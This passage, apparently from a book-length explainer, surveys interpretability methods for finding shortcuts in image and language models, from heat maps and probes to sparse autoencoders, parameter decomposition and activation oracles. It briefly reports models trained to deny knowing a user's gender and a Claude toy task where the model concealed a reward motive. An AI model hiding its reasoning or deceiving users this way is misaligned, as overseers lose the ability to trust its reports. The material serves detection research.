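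Pixels are often the wrong unit for an auditor's question. Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018, give a score to a concept that a person has named. To test for "metal tag", an auditor collects X-rays with tags and others without, runs them all through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and the direction in which it separates them, v, represents the concept. For each X-ray x in a class such as pneumonia, the auditor calculates

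sensitivity(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) stands for the activations at that layer and h computes the class score from them. A positive value means that moving the activations slightly towards "tag" would raise the pneumonia score. If this holds for 180 of 200 pneumonia X-rays, the concept scores 0.9.

This covers a whole class at once, in words a doctor can understand. But the score measures how often the effect is positive, not how large it is. Random collections of images can also produce high scores, so the auditor needs to repeat the test with such collections for comparison. If all the tagged examples came from one hospital, v may represent that hospital's scanner instead of its tag. The auditor also has to suspect tags already in order to test for them.

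Another relative of feature attribution traces a prediction back to the training data. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang showed in 2017 how to estimate what removing one training example would do, without retraining the model:

change in loss on the test case ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

L is the loss, n is the number of training examples, and the matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Roughly, a training example has a large influence if learning from it moved the parameters in a direction that matters for the test case.

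An auditor can rank the training images by their influence on a suspicious diagnosis. If the top 20 show very different lungs but all have a metal tag, the shortcut is fairly obvious, though a person still has to notice what the images have in common. If the network learned the shortcut from 5,000 tagged X-rays, the influence of each one may be tiny, because removing it changes almost nothing. H is also far too large to calculate exactly for a modern network, so researchers approximate it.

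### A horse classifier that read a tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that attribution can expose shortcuts. They studied two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 types of object. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the patterns in small patches of an image. The network had a much higher average precision overall (72.1% against 60.0%), but the two were nearly equal on horses (81.6% against 80.5%).

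Heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed that the network and the older classifier recognised horses in different ways. The network's relevance scores were concentrated on the horse and rider. For some photographs, the older classifier's scores were concentrated on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same online collection.

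The team then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The older classifier also labelled a sports car as a horse when they added the tag to its picture. These paired-input tests are much stronger evidence of whether a model relies on the tag than the heat maps alone.

Looking through thousands of heat maps is slow, so the team developed a method called SpRAy to sort them. It shrinks each heat map, for example to 20 × 20 squares, links it to the others it most resembles, and looks for groups with many links between members and few to other heat maps. A person then inspects the groups. For horses, SpRAy found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright photographs, and the tag in wide photographs. Sorting the photographs themselves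 did not separate out the tagged ones. The tag's split into two groups suggests that position affects the grouping, so a shortcut whose position varies between images would probably be harder to find this way.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had already reported the tag in *Analyzing Classifiers*, an earlier paper by much the same team, after looking at individual and average heat maps. SpRAy's success on horses was therefore a test on a known case. It was still a fairly good test, because horses came first when the team ranked all 20 types of object by how clearly the older classifier's heat maps split into groups.

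The newly discovered shortcut was in the neural network. The network needed square images, so the team had filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at the edges. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands, and the network had learned to associate these bands with aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 types by hand. To confirm it, they filled the strips in other ways. Random noise sharply lowered the aeroplane score, while sky-blue strips raised it for pictures without aeroplanes. This shortcut was weaker than the tag because the network did not rely mainly on the strips.

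Heat maps can also help when two features occur together. Both classifiers did better on horse pictures that contained hurdles, so an auditor who only split the test set might think both relied on hurdles. The heat maps suggested that only the older one did. The network was responding to the horse and parts of the rider, which tend to face the camera in mid-jump. More recently, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde et al., 2025) used interpretability methods to find and reduce shortcuts in four medical datasets.

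### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Large pre-trained models, on which developers build other tools, often learn general descriptions of images without task-specific labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in Nature Machine Intelligence, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in these descriptions. To explain why a model treats two images as similar, their tool, BiLRP, scores each pair of patches, one from each image.

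They first examined PubMedCLIP, a version of OpenAI's image-and-caption model CLIP adapted to medical images. A COVID-19 classifier built on it reached 88.6% accuracy, with both classes counted equally. But on images from one of its two sources, it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. In the pairs of positive X-rays that the team shows, the similarity PubMedCLIP computed came largely from writing on the images. PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on writing from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

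BiLRP found other cues in general-purpose models. CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. All three of the models that had trained without labels matched pictures of fish by the people holding them. To check, the team compared accuracy on ordinary test images with accuracy where the cue could no longer help:

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
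|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is convincing, because the researchers added the logo themselves and only CLIP's accuracy fell by much. When they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy on trucks with logos returned to 85.0%. The fish result is less clear. The model trained with labels also lost two points, so pictures with people may simply be harder to classify.

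They also studied a program that detects faulty products by comparing each photograph with pictures of faultless ones. Heat maps that separated coarse from fine detail showed that it relied partly on fine grain in the background. When the team switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths this grain away, the program missed 26% of faulty products, up from 4%. Blurring the images first restored overall performance to about its original level.

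Kauffmann and colleagues write that they are the first to show how widespread such effects are in models trained without labels, but parts of this were already known. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), by some of the same researchers, had found them in every fault detector it examined. Kauffmann and colleagues also note that others had reported the garbage-truck logo effect in models trained with labels. Such effects were likely to appear in the COVID-19 data, because the team had deliberately combined X-rays from different sources, as developers did early in the pandemic.

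## The view that the network's internal parts should be read directly

A heat map can show that the corner of an X-ray, where the tag sits, affected the diagnosis, but it doesn't show the steps the network computed between the image and the diagnosis. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace those steps by finding out which internal parts respond to the tag, what those parts pass on, and how the signal reaches the pneumonia score.

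### The argument for looking inside

Dario Amodei makes the best-known case for this work in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He repeats his colleague Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", meaning that developers set up the training but nobody writes the resulting rules. Since developers don't understand the mechanisms, they can't predict or rule out behaviour they haven't seen. They learn of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, only when somebody finds it by trial. Behaviour is an even poorer guide if a model might deceive people, and Amodei compares testing for deception by conversation to asking people whether they are terrorists.

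The argument also applies to shortcuts, where there is usually no deception. A model that relies on the metal tag and one that relies on the lung may get the same test score, but they would respond differently to a healthy patient with a tag, so their parameters must differ. The parameters determine the response to every possible input, including those no auditor has tried.

That information is useful only if someone can extract it. In April 2025, Amodei expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems this way by 2027.

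### Probes

The simplest method is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. The auditor runs several hundred X-rays, some with tags and some without, through the network and records the activations a at one layer. A standard fitting procedure then finds weights w and an offset b for

P(tag) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·a + b)))

If the probe recognises tags in new X-rays 98% of the time, that layer carries information about the tag, which is a first but weak sign of a shortcut. Only accuracy on new X-rays counts, because a probe on a layer with 768 activations can almost always fit up to 769 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random.

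A probe's high accuracy on new examples doesn't show that the network uses the information either, since the network may detect the tag at one layer and ignore it afterwards. Concept activation vectors, described earlier, can also be used to test whether moving the activations slightly in the probe's direction would change the diagnosis.

### Switching parts off and swapping activations

To test whether a part matters, researchers change it and run the rest of the network as usual. They may switch it off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Or they may run the network on two inputs and copy the part's activation from one run into the other. The effect of part a is then

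effect = m(x, with a set to its value for x′) − m(x)

where m is some number calculated from the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, illustrate this with the phrases "The teacher" and "The teachers", taking m to be log P("are") − log P("is"). Suppose m is −3 for the singular and +3 for the plural. If copying one neuron's activation from the plural run into the singular run raises m to −1, that neuron has an effect of 2, a third of the whole difference.

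An auditor could do this with two X-rays that differ only in the tag. Parts of the network that carry the tag's signal to the diagnosis would show an effect, and parts unrelated to the tag would not. A paired-input test on the same X-rays would show that the tag affects the diagnosis, but not which parts of the network carry its signal.

Testing parts one at a time can miss a shortcut that the network computes twice. If two neurons respond to the tag and a later layer uses whichever signal is larger, switching off either one alone changes nothing. Testing pairs would catch the shortcut, but 1,000 neurons form almost half a million pairs.

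Even single tests are slow, because each part needs its own run. Researchers therefore often estimate all the effects at once from the slopes:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a′ − a)

Like gradient heat maps, this estimate is unreliable where the output has levelled off. Marks and colleagues found the estimates generally good but too small in some early parts of the network. They instead averaged the slopes at ten points between the two activations, which is the idea behind Integrated Gradients.

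### The superposition hypothesis

Once auditors find an influential neuron, they still have to work out what it responds to. In early work on image networks, researchers found some neurons with a clear meaning, such as a car neuron that took input from wheel neurons. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic turned to language models, most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Some now dispute how unreadable neurons are.

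In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic argued for an explanation called the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network has more features to represent than neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons, and these directions overlap. The overlap does little harm if only a few features are present at once. The team trained tiny networks to pass five features through two neurons and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present, but it kept all five when each was absent 90% of the time, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

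The arrangement works only if features at non-neighbouring corners rarely appear together. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers as cos 72° ≈ 0.31 in each neighbour's direction and as −0.81 in the other two. If the next layer discards anything up to 0.31, a feature that appears alone comes through correctly. But when two non-neighbouring features appear together, each registers as 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and is discarded, while the absent feature between them registers as 0.62 and seems to be present.

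In a larger layer, such as one with 768 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.04, so thousands of features can share the layer with little interference. If the hypothesis is right, the signal for a metal tag may be spread over hundreds of neurons that also help represent ribs and scanner noise, so an auditor who inspects neurons one by one might never notice it.

### Sparse autoencoders

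If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, a second network may be able to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It takes the activations x, calculates a strength f for each feature on its list, and rebuilds the activations from the features' directions v:

x ≈ x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Training minimises

L = ‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is λ times the sum of the strengths, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. Marks and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so a feature of strength 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, and using it lowers the total loss only if it cuts the error by more than 0.2. They also fixed the length of every direction v at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt activations, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

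The autoencoder learns its features without anyone specifying what they should mean. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs on which a feature is strongest, checks how the output changes when the feature is removed, and writes a label. If one feature's strongest examples are all X-rays with a metal tag, and removing the feature lowers the pneumonia score, the auditor has found the shortcut without having suspected it. A probe could not have found an unsuspected shortcut, because someone has to choose what it is trained to detect.

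The method scales at least partly to commercial models. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

An autoencoder's training loss also penalizes errors in reconstructing the activations, regardless of how those activations affect the model's output. Leaving out a weak signal may barely increase this loss, even if the signal determines a diagnosis. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues trained failed to capture 1–15% of the variance in the activations, which could include a shortcut.

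### Circuits

Features can also form circuits, like those OpenAI's team found in its sparse language models. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin". In an X-ray classifier, a shortcut would appear as a path from a tag feature to the pneumonia score without passing through any lung feature.

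Marks and colleagues built such circuits for Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They trained 19 autoencoders for different points in the network, with more than 600,000 features in total. For a given behaviour, they estimated every feature's effect on the output, kept the features whose effects exceeded a threshold, and did the same for the connections. They also included whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, as unlabelled nodes, so a reader can see how much remains unexplained.

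To check a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

A faithfulness score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it performs no better than a model with every part set to its average. On tasks that required choosing the right verb form, circuits of fewer than 100 nodes achieved most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to achieve half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because each unlabelled node can carry far more information than a neuron. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does…", the researchers settled for 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

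### Removing a shortcut from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to repair a classifier with a shortcut. The classifier had to decide from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly, and nothing in the data indicated that the classifier should use profession rather than gender. The classifier was a linear model that used Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over the words of the biography.

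The researchers tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right only 61.9% of the time. When its answers were scored as guesses about gender, with "nurse" counted as "woman" and "professor" as "man", they were right 87.4% of the time.

In a procedure they call SHIFT, the team first built a circuit to explain the classifier's accuracy on the biased training data, which narrowed the 600,000 features to 67. They examined each one by looking at the passages of general text where it was strongest and the words it made more likely. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". In all, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task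 and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear model on the same biased data.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

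If a classifier doesn't use gender, its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time. The repaired classifier came close to that, and its average accuracy equalled that of a classifier trained on balanced data, though it was trained without any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Retraining on biased data might have brought the shortcut back through some other feature, which is also a risk when deleting the asthma column from a pneumonia model. That didn't happen here, presumably because the 55 features had carried most of the information about gender.

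The researchers could not repeat the procedure with neurons, because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to the gender shortcut, switching these off raised accuracy only to 75.5%. Switching off 55 autoencoder features picked in the same way raised it to 88.5%, no higher than switching off the features people had picked by reading them.

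However, a much simpler remedy works about as well. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that an ordinary classifier trained on the biographies without pronouns and gendered titles reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst group. It did less well, at 86.5%, with activations from the layer that Marks and colleagues had used. The post also traces much of SHIFT's success to the earliest features, which mostly reflect individual words. Removing just ten of these gave 85.6%. SHIFT may therefore have had much the same effect as deleting words like "she" and "Mrs", but with more work, and the post argues that the task was too easy to be a good test of the method.

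An auditor who didn't suspect gender wouldn't know which words to delete, but could have noticed it in the list of 67 features. Marks and colleagues, however, already knew about gender because they had built the training set around it. Their result is good evidence that people can remove a known shortcut by editing internal features, but weaker evidence that they would recognise an unfamiliar one, particularly one that doesn't correspond to a few obvious words.

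### Splitting the weights

An autoencoder describes activations on the data its developers ran through the model. Researchers at Goodfire, which OpenAI has engaged as an outside evaluator, argue that this makes it hard to predict what the model will do on different data, where shortcuts fail. They want to decompose the model's weights instead.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach. That version kept only a fixed number of the most influential components active, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the method more practical, partly by training a second network to estimate which components each input needs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to a small but complete language model.

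A network stores its weights in matrices, each of which turns one set of activations into another. The method writes a matrix W as a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

One piece measures how far the activations a point along v and adds that much of u, which is u·(v·a), to the result. In the X-ray classifier, the shortcut might be a piece whose v matches the tag and whose u raises the pneumonia score.

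For every input, the second network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible important for any one input. It also pushes the output to stay nearly the same whichever unimportant pieces are removed, wholly or partly. The training procedure searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, because the effects of different pieces can cancel. If one piece raises the output by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removed all supposedly unimportant pieces together would wrongly count these two as unimportant.

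The method split the 67-million-parameter model into about 10,000 active pieces, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each point in a text. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* traces how the model predicts "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One pathway carries a signal for femaleness forward from "princess", and another responds to "lost" and makes pronouns more likely. An auditor of the profession classifier would look for a pathway that carries a signal for femaleness to "nurse". The researchers also edited by hand a piece that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":(", and the model then gave every emoticon a shocked, round mouth.

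The pieces describe the model only roughly. When the team ran the model with only the important pieces, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. In a short search for damaging removals, removing pieces labelled unimportant changed the output moderately. A search eight times as long found removals that severely damaged it, so some of these pieces matter in combination. The method also depends on data more than its name suggests. The response to a metal tag must be somewhere in the weights, but if none of the images used for the decomposition contains a tag, the method need not give that response its own piece.

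### Turning activations into sentences

With all these methods, a person has to interpret numbers or lists of examples. Two newer methods use a language model to describe the activations in words.

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that developers have trained to answer questions about activations. The auditor records activations v while the original model reads some text, and inserts them into the oracle's own activations h at placeholder positions in a prompt:

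h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling makes the inserted signal as strong as the one already there. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after the recorded activations.

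In one test, the team used the oracle on models trained to tailor their answers to a user of one gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. The oracle usually named the right gender, even though the text it was asked about never mentioned it. An auditor investigating the chatbots that answered Black and White users differently could ask the oracle what ethnicity the activations suggest. As with a probe, the answer would not show that the model used this information.

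Oracles are often wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a subtler problem, which is that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Its answer could then be correct without revealing anything the auditor couldn't have learned by reading the text.

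Natural-language autoencoders do without the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model. One writes a description z of an activation h, and the other tries to recover h from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the recovered activation. A description that leaves out something important should make recovery harder. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be true or even readable, so the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. By the end, the recovered activations captured 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

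The method helped Anthropic explain a shortcut that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's message reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model seemed to be picking up faint signs that the user's first language was Russian. The team guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and later found such examples. In those examples, signs that the user spoke another language did predict a reply in that language. Anyone could see the failure in the model's replies, but the descriptions pointed to its cause.

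The descriptions also contain many false details. One, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several nearby words. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with other methods.

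One such check is to edit a description, convert the original and edited versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's activations. The researchers tried this on a toy task where the user asked for an odd number but the model's instructions mentioned a reward for even ones. Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers more often. This suggests that the description captured something the model was using, though the original behaviour was fragile and hard to reproduce.

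### What an auditor needs

None of these methods works with black-box access. A probe needs only the activations from one layer, but most of the others require the auditor to alter activations, compute gradients or train a copy of the model.

| Method | Data | Computing power | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples with and without a feature | Very little | Choosing the feature to look for |
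| Activation swapping | Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect | One run per part, or three passes to estimate every part | Choosing the pairs and the output to measure |
| Sparse autoencoders and circuits | About 2 billion words or word fragments for each autoencoder in the Pythia study | A large initial cost, then little per circuit | Labelling features and deciding which are relevant |
| Parameter decomposition | A large sample of ordinary text | Heavy training, so far on a small language model | Interpreting the pieces and their connections |
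| Activation oracle | About a million questions and answers | 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, 90 for one with 70 billion | Asking the right questions and checking the answers |
| Natural-language autoencoder | Ordinary text, plus written summaries to start from | About 580 GPU-hours for the main training stage on a 27-billion-parameter model | Spotting themes and confirming them by other means |

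A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the specialised chips that train AI models, so even the last figure is small compared with the computing needed to train a large model. Using a natural-language autoencoder also takes a lot of computing, because it writes about 500 word fragments for each activation, so covering every word of a long conversation is impractical.

Human attention may be the scarcer resource. At one minute each, the 67 features in the profession classifier's circuit would take about an hour to read, the 10,000 pieces of Goodfire's small model 167 hours, and the 30 million features of Claude 3 Sonnet 57 years without a break. Anthropic therefore has language models write many of the feature labels, so an auditor who relies on those labels must also check a second black-box model.

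## Do attributions reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

An auditor who already suspects a shortcut, such as a metal tag, can test for it directly and hardly needs a heat map. Heat maps would be far more useful if they could reveal a shortcut nobody had suspected. They have apparently done so at least once. Lapuschkin's team did not realise that its network used blue bands to recognise aeroplanes until software had sorted the heat maps. Critics reply that in most published successes the researchers already knew or suspected what they would find.

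### Classifiers with a planted tag, stripe or blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image classifiers to test how well explanations reveal them with and without advance knowledge of the shortcut. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays (to judge the maturity of children's bones), knee X-rays (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They altered the training images of one class by adding a tag with a hospital's initials, adding vertical stripes or blurring the background.

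They then checked that each model had really learned its shortcut:

spurious score = share of images that switch to the altered class when the signal is added

This score counts only images that lack the signal and that the model had put in another class. If adding a tag changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 out of 100 such hand X-rays, the score is 0.90. The team treated a model as dependent on the signal if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. These cut-offs make the comparison clean, but they exclude models that rely only partly on a shortcut, as the aeroplane network did.

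The team compared heat maps with an index of visual similarity, on which 1 means identical and two unrelated images score close to 0. It regarded 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. It used the index for three measures:

- **Known signal** compares the dependent model's heat map for an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
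- **Cause for concern** compares the heat maps of a dependent and a normal model for images without the signal. A high value is bad, because an auditor would see nothing odd about the dependent model.
- **False alarm** compares the heat maps of a normal and a dependent model for images with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal model would look guilty too.

These are the results for the hand X-rays, with the tag first and the blur second:

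| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation (gradients without their negative parts) | 0.81 / 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.51 |

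All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well and missed the blur. The knee X-rays and dogs gave similar results, with known-signal values of 0.47–0.88 for the tag and 0.13–0.35 for the blur. But the methods also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. The similarity between normal models' heat maps and the ideal map for the tag was 0.41–0.81.

The cause-for-concern column is harder to interpret. A value of 0.37 indicates only weak similarity, so the two models' heat maps did differ, even though Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail when the signal is unknown. But two normal models trained from different random numbers might differ just as much, and an auditor with a single model has no normal version to compare it with.

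The measure also assumes, pessimistically, that the auditor sees only images without the signal. The feature behind a shortcut is usually common in the held-out images, so an auditor who looks through them will probably come across it. For a visible signal like the tag, false alarms may therefore be the bigger problem, and a paired-input test can settle each one quickly. Such a test does not help with the blur, because the heat maps never point the auditor towards it.

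Other kinds of explanation did little better. Concept scores detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them by name, but scores for ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand a radiologist would examine, did not indicate a problem. Rankings of influential training images revealed a signal only if the auditor picked a test image that contained it. The team also tried software that cuts images into segments and treats these as candidate concepts, so nobody has to name them. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

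### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

The similarity index may not reflect what a person would notice, so the team also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible false signals. The table gives the median ratings.

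| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model with shortcut, no warning | Model with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any kind of explanation gave the flawed model a 3, compared with a 4 from people who saw none. The explanations seem to have made them a little more wary, but a 3 is only the middle of the scale. Those who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rated the flawed model unfavorably. However, the ratings measure trust, and someone may distrust a model without being able to say what is wrong with it.

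### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

An earlier study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), suggests why heat maps raise false alarms. It replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that explains the learning should change completely. Gradient maps did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random.

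With Integrated Gradients, many scores changed sign almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible long afterwards. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken these maps for sensible explanations. The same thing happened with networks trained on shuffled labels, which have no real connection to the images.

The team also ran the photographs through an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network. The resulting pictures looked very similar to some of the heat maps. This may explain why, on the hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting a known tag but worst on both other measures. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that mostly traces edges will highlight it whether or not the model uses it, while a blurred background has few edges to trace.

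### A theorem about scores that add up

A heat map that passes these checks may still not answer the auditor's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can do no better than random guessing at telling how a model responds to small changes in a feature. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity applies to additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, and requires each feature to get the score it would get if its curve were the whole model.

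A classifier with a single feature shows the idea of the proof. Let t be the darkness of the tag, from 0 (no tag) to 1 (black). The X-ray has t = 0.5, and the baseline is t = 0. All three of these classifiers output 0.1 without a tag and 0.5 for this X-ray:

| Classifier | Output as the tag darkens | Effect of a slightly darker tag on this X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 | Output rises |
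| B | Rises to 0.5 at t = 0.3, then stays flat | None |
| C | Rises to 0.7 at t = 0.3, then falls steadily | Output falls |

With one feature, completeness alone fixes the score at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in every case. Suppose the auditor calls a model sensitive to the tag with probability h whenever the score is 0.4. The auditor then correctly flags A with probability h and correctly clears B with probability 1 − h. These probabilities add up to 1, just as they would if the auditor tossed a coin.

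Linearity extends this to more features, since adding a separate function for the lung to each classifier leaves the tag's score at 0.4. The full proof relies on neural networks being able to take almost any shape between the baseline and the input. For any network, another can behave the same way near the input but have a different score, or behave differently there but have the same score. A score of zero is equally uninformative, because the output may rise and then return to its starting value between the baseline and the input.

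Heat maps still have some uses despite the theorem. In the example, the score of 0.4 is how much the output would fall if someone removed the tag, which is often what an auditor wants to know. With a single baseline, scores have this meaning whenever features don't interact, but not when they do, as in the earlier example of Shapley values. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models or to plain gradients, which are reliable for very small changes. It describes the worst case over all models a network could represent, although Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in experiments with eight standard datasets.

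More importantly, the theorem applies to auditors who draw conclusions from the scores alone. An auditor who notices a bright corner in an attribution map and then edits that corner of the image is using the score only as a hint. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on altered inputs, but the auditor must first decide what to look for.

Correlated features, which shortcuts always involve, also make attributions less reliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution fails even on very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring features in groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no full ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. If a hospital's tag and its scanner's grain always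 appear together, one trained copy of a classifier may rely on the tag and another on the grain. A ranking that is right about the first copy may then be wrong about the second.

### Information that people cannot see

Heat maps may still contain signs of a shortcut that people overlook. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the measures from the planted-shortcut study are too hard to interpret. In a toy example, perfect heat maps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure and 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure, while maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and 0.996.

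They therefore replaced the human auditor with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it has a shortcut. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They trained the classifier on 70 of each and tested it on the other 30 of each. Its accuracy is the divergence score, and 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information.

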